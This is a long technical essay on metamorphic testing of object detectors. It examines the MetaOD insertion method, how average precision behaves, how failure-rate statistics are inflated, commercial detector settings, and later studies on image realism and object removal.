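According to *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016), the PASCAL VOC version of AP matches each prediction to the ground-truth box of the same class that it overlaps most, if their IoU is above 0.5. Only the highest-scoring prediction for each box counts as correct. AP is the area under the smoothed precision-recall curve.

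Suppose an original image contains two cars, which the detector finds with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and these scores stay the same after the insertion. The table gives the AP for several possible outputs on the edited image, after the inserted object's detection is removed. The test requires an AP of 1, or 100%.

| Output for the edited image | AP | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Both cars | 1 | pass |
| Both cars and a spurious car at 0.6 | 1 | pass |
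| Both cars and a spurious car at 0.85 | 0.83 | error |
| Both cars and a spurious car at 0.95 | 0.67 | error |
| Only the car at 0.9 | 0.5 | error |

If the spurious car scores 0.6, it ranks below both real cars. Precision is 1 at recalls of 0.5 and 1. The spurious car then lowers precision to 2/3, but recall is already complete, so the area under the curve does not change. If the spurious car scores 0.85, it ranks second. Precision is 1 at a recall of 0.5, falls to 1/2, and rises to 2/3 when the second real car brings recall to 1. AP is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.83.

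By definition, AP equals 1 only if every detection in the original image has a match and no false detection of that class scores higher than the lowest-scoring match. A missed detection therefore always makes MetaOD's check fail, because recall never reaches 1, but a spurious detection does so only if it scores higher than that match.

Researchers who study accuracy scores know this property well. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2021) shows two outputs that have the same AP and differ only in one extra false detection with a low score. *Beyond mAP* (Jena, Zhornyak and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with ten real objects and ten predictions, nine of them correct. AP is 0.81 if the false prediction has the highest score and 0.9 if it has the lowest, which is the same AP as without the false prediction.

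The property is partly justified in a benchmark, because a false detection with a high score is worse than one with a low score. But it can mislead even there. In one comparison by Jena and colleagues, a softer form of NMS added 286 false detections along with 5 correct ones, and the false ones did not lower AP. The property is less justified in MetaOD, because once a tester has fixed a confidence threshold, every detection above it is part of the detector's answer, and a false car detection at 0.6 is as much a change in that answer as a lost detection.

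Whether the check catches a spurious detection also depends on the other objects in the image. If the original image had contained a third, distant car with a score of 0.55, the spurious car at 0.6 would have outranked it. AP would have been 0.92, and the test would have recorded an error. A small difference in score can also change the result when two scores are close. In the scene with two cars, a spurious car passes at 0.79 but fails at 0.81.

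Spurious detections of a new class may not affect mAP at all. If the detector reports a dog in the street with two cars, the original output has no dogs, so recall for dogs is zero divided by zero. Reinke and colleagues warn that scoring one image at a time often produces undefined values like this, and that researchers have to decide how to treat them. Benchmark programs commonly average only over the classes that occur in the ground truth. Under that convention, the dog does not change mAP even with a score of 0.99. The problem hardly arises in a benchmark with thousands of images, where nearly every class occurs somewhere, but MetaOD compares one pair of images at a time. Many of the stranger errors in the elephant paper were of this kind. For example, a pasted bear caused a detector to report a kite, a knife and a mobile phone.

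A changed label is easier to catch. If the detector labels a couch as a chair in the edited image, the couch is missing from its output, and AP for couches falls to 0 if that was the only couch.

In practice, the check always enforces the rule that Valle and colleagues give for medical images, but it only sometimes enforces the ban on new detections. MetaOD therefore probably undercounts spurious detections.

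A second comparison with the roles reversed would fix the check. If the program treats the edited image's detections as the ground truth and the original image's detections as the predictions, the spurious car at 0.6 becomes a ground-truth object with no match, so recall reaches only 2/3 and the test records an error. The spurious dog also counts, because its class now occurs in the ground truth and has an AP of 0. A simpler way to get the same result is to pair the boxes across the two lists directly and report any unpaired box in either list.

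Requiring an AP of exactly 100% has an advantage over the matching score of Rosenfeld and colleagues, which averages over the scene. Losing one car out of two lowers AP to 50%, and losing the lowest-scoring car out of ten lowers it to 90%. MetaOD records an error in both cases, whereas a limit of 80% would miss the second. The size of the drop also means little when a photograph contains few objects. *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026), a study of kidney scans, found that with five or fewer real cases in a class, swapping two predictions in the ranking could change AP by more than 20 percentage points. Most classes in a single street photograph have no more than five objects.

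The check is much more tolerant of changes in box position. With a cut-off of 0.5, a box 100 pixels wide can move 33 pixels to the side and still match its old position, since the IoU is 67/133, or just over 0.5. MetaOD would pass a detector whose boxes moved this far, although the shift could make a self-driving car misjudge the distance to an obstacle.

### Cutting out and choosing objects

Wang and Su use YOLACT, a fast segmentation model released in 2019, to collect objects for MetaOD to insert, so people don't have to outline them by hand. YOLACT produces a set of rough masks for the whole photograph, then predicts how to combine them to mark the pixels of each object. MetaOD copies the marked pixels and stores them as a cut-out.

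The system then discards the smallest 90% of the cut-outs, because small ones have little detail, look blurred when enlarged and often show only a fragment of a partly hidden object. The remaining cut-outs can still have faults. A mask that is a few pixels too wide includes a strip of the old background, and one that is too narrow cuts off part of the object.

For each photograph, MetaOD looks for a cut-out that resembles an object already in the photograph. It measures resemblance with an average hash, a short code for the pattern of light and dark in a picture. The usual version shrinks the picture to 8 by 8 grey pixels, computes their average brightness, and writes 1 for each pixel brighter than the average and 0 for the rest. Two pictures count as similar if their 64-digit codes differ in few places.

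For example, a 2-by-2-pixel picture with brightness values of 200, 180, 40 and 60 has an average of 120 and the code 1100. A darker picture with values of 150, 90, 30 and 50 has an average of 80 and the same code. A picture with values of 60, 40, 190 and 170, which is light at the bottom instead of the top, has the code 0011, which differs from 1100 in all four places.

The method is quick and unaffected by overall brightness, but crude. A white sheep and a white van can have similar codes if both are light in the middle and dark at the edges. When the method works well, it adds another sheep to a flock instead of an elephant to a living room, which weakens the objection that the detector failed only because the combination of objects is absurd. Adding a similar object may also make a different kind of failure more likely, because a second sheep next to the first can take part in an NMS chain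 reaction that an elephant could not.

After choosing a cut-out, MetaOD resizes it to suit the scene. Without this step, a dog from a close-up could be larger than the cars in a distant street.

### Searching for a position

MetaOD first places the object near an existing one. If the detector makes an error there, the system tries to move the object closer to the centroid of the existing objects, which is the average of their positions. It goes half of the remaining distance, runs the detector again, and continues as long as the error persists. In outline, the search works like this:

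```
c = centroid of the existing objects
p = a free position near an existing object

if there is no error with the object at p:
    try another starting position

while p and c are more than a pixel apart:
    q = the point halfway between p and c
    if the object at q would overlap another object:
        stop
    if there is no error with the object at q:
        stop
    p = q

return p
```

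If an object starts 240 pixels from the centroid, the search places it at 120, 60 and 30 pixels. If the error occurs at 120 and 60 but not at 30, the search returns the position at 60. This takes four edited images, including the one at the starting position. Moving the object to the centroid in steps of 5 pixels would take about fifty.

The saving matters most for commercial services, which charge for each image. In their random trials, Rosenfeld and colleagues made about a thousand edited images for each pair of photographs, which is practical with a model on one's own computer but quickly becomes expensive with a paid service. Repeatedly halving the distance brings an object from 240 pixels away to within a pixel of its target in only eight steps, and in most scenes an existing object gets in the way sooner.

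The search stops the first time the detector succeeds, so it may miss a closer position that causes an error. In the elephant experiment, errors appeared and disappeared as the object moved, rather than becoming steadily rarer or steadily more common towards the centroid. In the example, the detector might be correct at 30 pixels and wrong again at 20. The search still returns a position closer than the starting one, which is enough for its purpose of making the picture look more natural. Wang and Su assume that an object looks more natural among the others than away from them, and also try to measure how natural their images are.

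The centroid is an imperfect guide because the search uses only positions in the picture, not the surface at each position. In a photograph of cars parked on both sides of a river, the centroid could lie in the water, and MetaOD would move a pasted car towards it.

*MultiTest* starts with cars in natural positions and searches for scenes that make the detector's errors worse, whereas MetaOD starts from an error and makes the image more natural. The *MultiTest* program inserts up to three cars one after another and tries up to five positions for each. After each attempt, it computes an error score that weights missed objects at 0.5 and false detections and badly placed boxes at 0.25 each. Errors near the vehicle count more because missing a nearby car could lead to a collision. The program keeps the edited scene only if the score rises, then adds the next car to that scene.

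### The pilot study

Wang and Su chose to insert objects near existing ones because of a pilot study on 50 COCO photographs, in which they found 1,454 errors with random placement and 2,529 with placement near existing objects. Their results list 14,850 edited images, or 297 per photograph. The error rates were 9.8% and 17.0% if each method produced that many images, or 19.6% and 34.1% if the two methods shared them equally. In both cases, placement near existing objects found 74% more errors with the same number of edited images.

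Feature interference could explain the result, since a car pasted next to a cyclist changes more of the area that affects the cyclist's score than a car pasted in the opposite corner does. Chain reactions in NMS could also explain it, since candidate boxes are more likely to overlap when two objects are close together. The pilot cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Part of the increase may come from how the program compares detections. When two cars stand side by side, the detector is more likely to put one box around both, and the program is more likely to confuse the new car's box with the old one's. Some of the additional errors could therefore be boxes matched to the wrong car. A person would have to look at a sample of the images to find out how many.

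Even the lower estimate for random placement, 9.8%, is about twice the 4.5% that Rosenfeld and colleagues measured for objects that touched no other box. The figures are hard to compare because the studies used different photographs, detectors and criteria for what counted as a change. MetaOD's stricter criterion alone could produce the gap, since it counts the loss of any single object as an error, while the score in the earlier study could stay above 0.5 after such a loss.

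The 14,850 images come from only 50 photographs, so a few sensitive photographs could account for many of the errors, as in the elephant experiment. The difference between 1,454 and 2,529 is large enough that inserting an object near others probably causes more errors in general, but the factor of 1.74 could be quite different on another 50 photographs.

### What the search does to failure rates

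A program that looks for positions where a detector fails will find more failures than one that does not. This helps anyone who wants to find faults or collect images for retraining, but it makes the results unsuitable for estimating how often the detector fails in ordinary use.

Suppose a detector fails at 4.5% of positions, as in the last row of Rosenfeld and colleagues' results, and that failures at different positions are independent. A tester who tries one position in each photograph finds an error in 4.5% of photographs. With the same detector, the figure is 37% for 10 positions, 60% for 20, and 90% for 50. Neighbouring positions tend to fail together, so the real figures would rise more slowly, but the share of photographs with at least one error would still depend heavily on how many positions the tester tried.

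The halving step can inflate the counts further. It begins only after an error, and each successful move produces another edited image with an error, usually involving the same object. If a tester counts all of these images, one missed cyclist can appear as four or five failures. A search that keeps only the edited scenes with a higher error score, as in *MultiTest*, inflates the results even more. A failure rate computed from those scenes would be high for almost any detector, because the search discards the scenes that caused no trouble.

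The rate is distorted in this way when the tester chooses positions after seeing whether the detector fails there, not simply because the positions are near other objects. Real cars park beside other cars and real cups stand beside plates, so positions near existing objects may represent ordinary scenes better than random ones do. A tester who fixed the positions in advance and counted every attempt, including those without an error, would get a meaningful rate for that kind of placement. The two rates in the pilot study are closer to this than the output of the full search is.

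Comparisons between detectors are more robust, provided each detector gets the same photographs, objects and number of attempts. If one detector then fails on twice as many starting positions as another, it is probably less stable. The number of detections still matters, because a detector that finds ten objects in a scene can lose more detections than one that finds three.

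## What MetaOD found in eight detectors

Wang and Su ran MetaOD on services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, and on four pretrained models from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. They inserted objects from a collection of 5,843 extracted objects into 500 COCO photographs. Of the 292,206 edited images, 38,345 (13.1%) caused an error, and the rates for individual detectors ranged from 10.5% to 15.6%. The experiment cost about $538, or 1.4 cents per error. These numbers come from the 2019 version of the paper. The abstract of the 2020 conference version gives only "tens of thousands" of failures.

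The 13.1% figure is higher than the rate at which ordinary insertions caused errors because of how Wang and Su counted the images MetaOD produced while moving objects closer together.

### The failure rate for a single insertion

The eight detectors found 28,282 objects in the original images, about seven per photograph for each detector. MetaOD made ten edited images for each object, which gives 282,820 first insertions. In the other 9,386 images in the total, MetaOD had moved the inserted object towards the centre of the group and the detector failed again. The total excludes images that the detector got right after the move, so every relocated image counted is a failure, which raises the overall failure rate.

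The table separates the two groups. Amazon's detector found 3,750 objects, so it had 37,500 first insertions.

| Images | Number | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First insertions, Amazon | 37,500 | 4,621 | 12.3% |
| First insertions, other seven detectors | 245,320 | 24,338 | 9.9% |
| First insertions, all eight detectors | 282,820 | 28,959 | 10.2% |
| Relocated images, all eight detectors | 9,386 | 9,386 | 100% |
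| All images | 292,206 | 38,345 | 13.1% |

For example, suppose a tester makes 100 insertions and 10 of them cause errors. The program then moves each of those 10 objects once, and the error persists in 3 cases. The detector has now made 13 errors on 110 edited images, a rate of 11.8%. Leaving out the 7 moves that ended in a correct answer raises the rate to 12.6% (13 errors in 103 images), although the rate for plain insertion is still 10%.

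MetaOD's total leaves out at most 28,959 images, one for each initial failure, because each search stops the first time the detector's output is correct. Including that many would raise the total to 321,165 images and lower the failure rate from 13.1% to 11.9%, so the rate for everything MetaOD tried was between those two figures. That rate mixes ordinary insertions with positions that the program chose because the detector had just failed nearby. The 10.2% rate therefore better measures how often inserting an object changes the other detections.

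Wang and Su also state that relocated images make up 32.4% of all failures. The correct share is 9,386 / 38,345, or 24.5%. Dividing by the 28,959 failures on first insertions instead gives 32.4%, so they probably used the wrong denominator. Since one search can produce several relocated images, at most 32.4% of the initial errors persisted after even one move towards the centre. For most initial errors, either the error disappeared at the next position or another object blocked the move.

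The 10.2% is between the 4.5% that Rosenfeld and colleagues measured without overlap and the 17.0% or more that Wang and Su found near existing objects in their pilot study. The pilot's 50 photographs may have been more sensitive than the main experiment's 500.

The large number of images makes the percentages look more precise than they are. If Amazon's 37,500 insertions were independent trials, the 95% margin of error around 12.3% would be about 0.3 percentage points. But they all come from 500 photographs, an average of 75 insertions per photograph. In the worst case, a detector would fail on every insertion in some photographs and on none in the others, which would leave only 500 independent trials and a margin of about 2.9 points. The real margin is probably between the two. Each of the 5,843 cut-out objects also appears at least 48 times on average across the 282,820 images, so one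 badly outlined object could cause many errors.

### Missed and spurious detections

Wang and Su looked at about 800 images by hand and found only recognition failures, in which the detector reported different objects rather than just moving a box. If those images were a random sample of the failures, at most about 0.4% of all failures, or roughly 140 images, are likely to be of another kind.

This is partly because the check ignores all but very large shifts of a box. The hand inspection confirms that the reported errors are not trivial box movements, but it does not show that the detectors locate objects stably.

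Recognition failures include both missed and spurious detections. In a self-driving car, missing a cyclist can lead to a collision, while detecting one who isn't there can lead to needless braking. Wang and Su don't report separate counts for the two, and no later study seems to have done so for these detectors.

Counting them would have required no human work, since a program can pair the boxes directly and count the unpaired ones in each list. A couch relabeled as a chair would appear in both counts, so it makes sense to report label changes separately. The count of spurious detections would probably still be too low, because MetaOD's check misses some of them.

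COCO's human labels could also have shown which of the detector's answers was wrong. A lost detection that matches a labelled cyclist is almost certainly a real miss, and the labels stay valid after the insertion because the new object doesn't cover any labelled object. Labelling new photographs would also have been inexpensive. At about 3.6 cents per box, the commercial price that Griffin and colleagues assume, labelling seven objects in each of 500 photographs would cost $126, less than a quarter of the cost of the experiment. At this scale, MetaOD's main benefit is that it produces many test images from a few photographs. The saving on labels matters more for someone who wants to use many thousands of different scenes.

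### Why the rates do not rank the detectors

MetaOD tested each detector on its own set of edited images, so the figures, which range from 10.5% to 15.6%, don't reliably rank the detectors. It placed new objects around the ones the detector had already found in a photograph. If two detectors found different things in the same photograph, they received different edited images, and different numbers of them.

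A detector that misses most of a crowd can look more stable than one that finds it, because it has fewer detections for an insertion to disturb. Suppose that an insertion has a 1.5% chance of disturbing any given detection, independently of the others. The chance that at least one changes is then 4.4% in a scene with 3 detections and 20.3% in a scene with 15.

The ten insertions per object add to this effect. A photograph with 2 detections contributes 20 images, and one with 20 detections contributes 200. If the detector fails on 3% of insertions in the first and 20% in the second, averaging the two rates gives 11.5%, but pooling all 220 images gives 18.5%. The published rates therefore mostly reflect crowded scenes, especially for detectors that find many objects in them.

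Amazon's detector found an average of 7.5 objects per photograph, compared with 7.0 for the other seven detectors, but this explains only a little of its higher failure rate. At the same 1.5% chance of failure per detection, the extra objects would raise the rate from 10.0% to 10.7%, whereas the actual gap is 2.4 points. The rest could come from a less stable network, a few crowded photographs or the service's settings.

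The detectors also use different lists of classes, and Google's service makes finer distinctions than COCO's 80 classes. In the sample output in Google Cloud's *Detect multiple objects*, the service labels part of a bicycle as "Bicycle wheel" with a score of 0.90 and "Tire" with a score of 0.56, with identical boxes. If an insertion lowered the second score enough to remove "Tire" from the output, MetaOD would record a missed tire even though the wheel was still detected. This kind of error cannot occur with a detector whose only class for these objects is "bicycle".

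IBM's detector may not belong among the commercial services. The address that Wang and Su give for it is that of the MAX Object Detector, a free program that anyone could download and run, with instructions on Ecosyste.ms. IBM also offered a public demonstration of it. The program offers two detectors from TensorFlow's own collection, a small SSD model by default and a Faster R-CNN model. Wang and Su may therefore have tested three commercial services and five TensorFlow models. IBM's detector was also trained on photographs from COCO, the source of the 500 test photographs, so its training data may have included some of them.

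A tester could rank the detectors more fairly by using COCO's labels to choose the insertion positions, inserting the same objects for every detector, and counting only changes to objects that all the detectors had found in the original image.

### Default settings and changing models

Some violations may come from the software around the network. The services' current documentation describes several settings that could cause them, although the defaults may have differed in 2019.

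The confidence threshold is the most familiar. AWS's *Rekognition / Client / detect_labels*, the reference page for Amazon's service, gives a default of 55%, while IBM's program uses 0.7. Neither value is inherently more stable, because stability depends on how many detections score just above the threshold. These are often small objects. In the sample output of Microsoft's *Object detection (version 4.0)*, a keyboard scores 0.51 and a kitchen appliance 0.501, and their boxes cover 1.4% and 1.9% of the picture. The laptop and the person, which are much larger, both score about 0.85. If Microsoft's cut-off is 0.5, as these scores suggest, a drop of 0.002 would lose the appliance.

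Amazon and IBM both let the user lower the threshold in a request, so a tester can investigate a lost detection by running the edited image again at, say, 0.3. If the missing cyclist reappears with a confidence score of 0.54, the insertion barely affected the network. If the cyclist is still absent, the effect was much larger. Both cases are violations at the default threshold, and a customer who uses it loses the cyclist either way, but a developer would want to fix the second kind first.

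A limit on the number of detections a service returns can produce a violation even when the network works perfectly. Google's service returns ten results unless the request specifies a different number. Suppose it finds ten objects in a photograph, and the least certain is a cup with a score of 0.52. The tester inserts a car, which the network detects with a score of 0.90. The service can return only ten of the eleven detections, so it leaves out the cup. MetaOD excludes the car from the comparison, finds only nine of the original ten objects, and reports a violation, although the cup's score has not changed.

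This would happen in nearly every edited image of such a photograph, if the service detects the inserted object. Crowded photographs would also count heavily in the total, because there are ten insertions per object. If Wang and Su used the default, the limit could account for a considerable part of Google's failure rate. Requesting more results than any photograph needs would avoid the problem. Amazon's limit is 1,000 labels, so the problem hardly arises with its service.

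Microsoft warns that its detector generally misses objects that are "arranged closely together", such as a stack of plates, and objects that take up less than 5% of the image. MetaOD tends to insert an object near an existing one that it resembles, so it may often create such close arrangements. A detection failure caused by this still violates the insertion relation, and customers need to know how often it happens. But Microsoft discloses this weakness, so MetaOD's contribution in that case is to measure it.

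A cloud service can also change between two requests. Google lets customers choose between a "stable" model, the default, and the "latest" one, but neither name refers to a fixed version. If Google replaced the model between a tester's requests for the original and edited images, the outputs could differ for reasons unrelated to the inserted object. Amazon returns its model's version number with every answer, and so does the sample answer in Microsoft's *Object detection*, which describes an older version of the service. A tester can use these numbers to discard any pair of images processed by different versions.

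Sending the unedited photograph twice gives a more general control. Any difference between the two answers comes from instability in the service, and the tester can subtract the rate of these differences from the rate for edited images. The second copy should go through the same image-processing software as the edited images, because saving a photograph again as a JPEG slightly alters pixels throughout the image. Results from Rosenfeld and colleagues and other groups' tests of context make it very unlikely that such effects explain most of the 28,959 failures, but nobody knows how many they explain for the cloud services.

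### The tested systems since 2019

The failure rates describe products as they were in 2019, and most of those products have since changed or disappeared. Microsoft announced in its *Updates Archives* (2023) that developers would not be able to use versions 1.0 to 3.1 of its Computer Vision service after 13 September 2026. These almost certainly include the version that MetaOD tested. The sample response for the older surviving version names a model from May 2021, well after the test.

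The newer versions will also disappear when Microsoft closes the whole image-analysis service on 25 September 2028. Microsoft's suggested replacements include GPT models, which are general-purpose generative models. A GPT model asked for a list of boxes may not return usable confidence scores. MetaOD's check needs scores to order the detections, so without them a tester would have to pair the boxes directly.

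Amazon still offers Rekognition. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*, the company closed streaming video analysis and bulk image analysis to new customers on 30 April 2026 and left the other features unaffected. Rekognition is also absent from *Services in Sunset*, AWS's list of services it plans to end. Google still offers object detection through its Vision service. Neither company documents a way for customers to request its 2019 model, so outsiders can't repeat the original test on it.

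The open-source systems are easier to recover but no longer current. IBM's developers last changed the MAX Object Detector's code in May 2023. The other four models came from TensorFlow's Object Detection API. Its developers no longer keep it compatible with new versions of the software it depends on, and they refer users to two newer collections. Someone with the old model files and old versions of the supporting software could still rerun these detectors and check Wang and Su's counts.

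Later work on inserted objects has mostly used open-source detectors, which are free to run and don't change without notice. For example, the tool *ObjTest* inserts, removes and replaces objects in photographs from COCO, PASCAL VOC and BDD. Its developers tested three sizes of the detector YOLOv5 and no commercial service. There seems to be no published test of the insertion relation on the detectors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell today, so their current failure rates are unknown.

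## 2021–2022: plausible placement, and whether a violation is a fault

A developer whose detector fails MetaOD's test can object that no camera would have produced the edited image, so the detector might never make that mistake in use. Shao (2021), in *Testing Object Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems via 3D Reconstruction*, raises this objection to earlier tests with synthetic images, arguing that if a picture doesn't look real to people, a failure on it may not reflect the detector's ability. A developer can also accept that the image is realistic but argue that the detector was right to change its answer, because the objects in a scene are evidence about each other.

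### MetaOD's measure of naturalness

One of Wang and Su's two replies to the objection about realism is that their comparison excludes the inserted object. But a badly pasted car can still disturb the detection of a cyclist beside it, for example through its unnatural edges, and MetaOD counts that as an error.

Their other reply is to compare histograms of the gradients in the original and edited images. The gradient at a pixel is how sharply the brightness changes between that pixel and its neighbours. It is close to zero in a clear sky and large along the outline of a roof. Each histogram records the share of pixels in each range of gradients, and the overlap of two histograms is the sum of the smaller share in each range. Wang and Su report overlaps of 98.0% to 98.9% between original and edited images, and under 50% between random pairs of photographs.

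These figures depend mostly on the size of the inserted object. A car of 96 by 64 pixels covers 2% of a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels. The table shows made-up histograms for such a photograph, with the car pasted onto the road and into the sky.

| Gradient | Original image | Car on the road | Car in the sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 69.2% | 68.8% |
| Medium | 20% | 20.3% | 20.7% |
| High | 10% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
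| Overlap with original | 100% | 99.2% | 98.8% |

The car in the sky has an overlap of 98.8%, near the top of Wang and Su's range. The overlap could not fall much below 98% wherever the car was placed, because 98% of the pixels are the same in both images. Turning the car upside down would also make almost no difference.

The comparison with random pairs doesn't help to judge whether the edited images are natural. Both photographs in a random pair are real, yet their overlap is under 50%, so a low overlap doesn't mean that an image is unnatural. A high overlap shows only that the edited image is similar to the original.

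Wang and Su took the measure from *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015), where it made more sense. Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed pictures from a network's internal features and compared them with the original photographs. Their program computed every pixel, so the histogram could reveal a picture that was too noisy or too smooth throughout. They also showed pairs of reconstructions to 13 people and asked which was easier to understand. In a similar study of MetaOD's images, people could judge whether each object is somewhere it could really be.

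### Conforming images and perspective

Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022), in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, make the objection about realism more precise. They call an image conforming if it could be a photograph of some arrangement of the real world. They consider a system's failure on a non-conforming image a likely false positive, meaning a failure that would not occur in reality.

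A conforming image can still be very unusual. A photograph of a real elephant in a living room would conform. Rosenfeld and colleagues' elephant does not, because it has a cut-out edge and casts no shadow. Woodlief and colleagues particularly want images of rare events, such as overturned vehicles and cars crossing into oncoming traffic, because ordinary driving produces few of them.

A conforming image must have correct perspective. Shao's method estimates a photograph's vanishing point, where parallel lines such as the edges of a straight road appear to meet. On a flat road, with the camera pointing straight ahead, this point lies on the horizon and determines how large a car should be at each position.

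Suppose the camera is 1.5 metres above the road. Anything at that height appears level with the horizon, so the roof of a car 1.5 metres tall reaches the horizon at any distance. If its wheels are 200 pixels below the horizon, the car is 200 pixels tall, and if they are 50 pixels below, it is 50 pixels tall. A 200-pixel car pasted with its wheels 50 pixels below the horizon would appear 6 metres tall.

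Shao also builds 3D models of vehicles from real photographs. A program can turn a 3D model to face along the road, which it can't do with a flat cut-out that shows the car from only one angle. The method adds vehicles to blank spaces in photographs, as the insertion relation requires, and Shao tried it on 500 driving photographs from the Apollo dataset. Shao expected the results to look more natural than randomly composed images, but the abstract doesn't include a measurement of this.

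### Adding cars and people to labelled photographs

Woodlief and colleagues' experiment was much larger, but it did not test the insertion relation itself. They used human labels to judge the output of five segmentation systems, which assign a class to every pixel. Their photographs came from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes that each took more than 90 minutes to label by hand. When their program adds a car, it also relabels the pixels the car covers as "car", so the test covers the new object as well as the old ones and shows which of a system's two answers is wrong.

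The program copies an unobstructed car or person from one photograph to the same pixel position in another. If the cameras are alike and the vanishing points match, the object then has the right size for its place on the road. Before each insertion, the program makes three checks, all of them fairly loose:

- The vanishing points of the two photographs must be in the same quadrant of the picture. A quadrant is half as tall as the picture, so the horizons can still differ considerably. If the horizon is 100 pixels higher in the new photograph, a car that was 200 pixels tall should now be 300 pixels tall, but the program doesn't resize it.
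- The lower left corner of the object's bounding box must be on the road. The right side of a car can still end up on the pavement.
- The object's median brightness must be within about 2% of that of the pixels it will cover. This confuses paint with lighting. A white car in sunlight would probably fail the check on sunlit asphalt, and a dark car photographed in sunlight could pass it on a shaded road.

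Woodlief and colleagues removed 42 of the 3,475 photographs because the best system scored below 95% on them. They then made 150,000 edited images, adding a car in 50,000, adding a person in another 50,000, and changing the colour of an existing car in the rest. They ran all five systems on every image and recorded an inconsistency if the share of correctly labelled pixels fell by at least 1 percentage point from the original image to the edited one.

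| Edit | Runs, all five systems | Inconsistencies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car added | 250,000 | 877 | 0.35% |
| Person added | 250,000 | 280 | 0.11% |
| Car recoloured | 250,000 | 53 | 0.02% |

The 1,210 inconsistencies came from 884 edited images. The two systems with the best benchmark scores accounted for 57% of them, so the more accurate systems were not more stable.

These rates are far below the 10.2% for single insertions in MetaOD's main experiment, but the difference doesn't show that careful placement prevents most failures. A Cityscapes photograph has 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, so 1% of it is about 21,000 pixels, while a pedestrian 200 pixels tall and 70 wide covers at most 14,000. A segmentation system could lose this pedestrian completely without causing an inconsistency, whereas losing a single detection violates the insertion relation.

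Woodlief and colleagues also let new objects cover old ones, which the insertion relation forbids. In one example, they added a person in front of a bus, and a system relabelled the bus as a train. In another, they added a car that partly hid a truck. The system labelled much of the truck as a building, and the share of correct pixels fell by 23.3 points. Both labels are wrong, but the covering may have contributed to the errors.

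### How many failures came from unrealistic images

To estimate the number of false positives, Woodlief and colleagues looked at every image that caused a drop of 5 points or more, and at a tenth of those with smaller drops. They counted an image as a false positive if any one of the three considered it non-conforming.

| System | Drop of 1–5 points | Drop of 5–10 points | Drop of 10 points or more |
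|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA SemSeg | 11% | 67% | 50% |
| EfficientPS | 43% | 47% | 53% |
| DecoupleSegNet | 38% | 75% | no cases |
| SDCNet | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| HRNetV2+OCR | 28% | 67% | no cases |

The objection about realism therefore applies to many of the failures, but not all. Between 57% and 89% of the smaller drops were on images that all three reviewers accepted.

For four of the five systems, false positives were more common among the larger drops, although some of these percentages come from very few images, as the whole experiment had only 20 drops above 10 points. Woodlief and colleagues suggest that developers could examine the largest drops first. A high share of the first images would then be bad, but judging each one takes only a few seconds.

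The false-positive rates also don't show how many failures the unrealistic editing caused. If 40% of all the edited images were non-conforming, a rate of 40% among the failures would suggest that conformity made no difference. To find out, someone would also have to judge images on which the systems did not fail. Woodlief and colleagues trained a classifier on more than 48,000 images to filter out the non-conforming ones, but it learned to distinguish edited images from unedited ones instead. They considered it too much work to check 24,000 edited images by hand, but a random sample of 300 would be enough for a rough estimate, and a person could judge those in 25 minutes at 5 seconds each.

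In the non-conforming images, some cars were much too small for their surroundings, and one stood on top of a person walking a dog. Others had no shadow or had bright reflections under a cloudy sky, and some cut-outs were incomplete. Recolouring also produced false positives, for instance when glare on a car turned into coloured blotches.

A ban on overlapping objects would have prevented the accident with the dog walker. Woodlief and colleagues rejected this ban because objects that overlap in a picture may be far apart in the world, and because it would rule out many interesting scenes. A more general problem is that the program never adds shadows, so almost every insertion into a sunlit street is non-conforming by the strict definition. The reviewers must have accepted many images without the correct shadows, probably because people rarely notice missing shadows.

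### Removing an object

A tester can also remove an object from a photograph instead of inserting one, and the detector should still find every remaining object. Wang and Su had mentioned removal as future work. *Object Removal for Testing Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method for driving scenes.

One advantage of removing objects is that it can reveal errors the developer can't blame on unrealistic editing. For example, if the detector finds a cyclist only after the program removes a parked car, but a person can plainly see the cyclist in the original image, then the detector missed the cyclist in an unedited photograph.

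If the detector finds the cyclist before the removal but not after, the edit may again be at fault, because the program had to fill the hole where the car was. Woodlief and colleagues also tried removal, using a generative model to fill the holes. In their example the car was gone, but distortions and odd lighting on the road suggested that something had been there. The results became less realistic as the holes grew. The program also has to invent whatever was behind the car, so if the detector reports a new object in the filled area, the program may have painted that object.

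Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Testing of Image Captioning Systems*, used insertion to test programs that describe a photograph in a sentence. They expected the new caption to mention only the original objects and the inserted one, and to use singular and plural nouns correctly. Their tool, MetaIC, found 16,825 pairs of images with faulty captions from a Microsoft service and five other models. Between 84.9% and 98.4% of the pairs it reported contained real errors.

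### Should other objects matter at all?

Even when an edited image is perfectly realistic, a detector might miss a cyclist that it found in the original. Whether this is a fault depends partly on whether a detector should use one object as evidence about another.

Tian and colleagues think a detection should depend on the object itself, so their relation requires a similar result after the surroundings change. They give the example of a classifier that labels any picture "wolf" if the background is bright. Such a model can correctly label many photographs of wolves in snow but will fail on a wolf against a dark background.

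However, an object's surroundings can help identify it. *Context in object detection* (Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 265 publications, describes context as an effective way to improve detection, especially when an object is small, blurred or half hidden. A detector that ignored the monitor behind a blurred keyboard would lose useful evidence that the object is a keyboard.

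The background can help a classifier recognize an object, but it can also mislead it. *Noise or Signal* (2020) trained classifiers on pictures that showed only backgrounds. These classifiers picked the correct one of nine classes for about 40–50% of ordinary photographs, compared with 11% for guessing. But models also misclassified objects because of the background, especially when it belonged to a different class.

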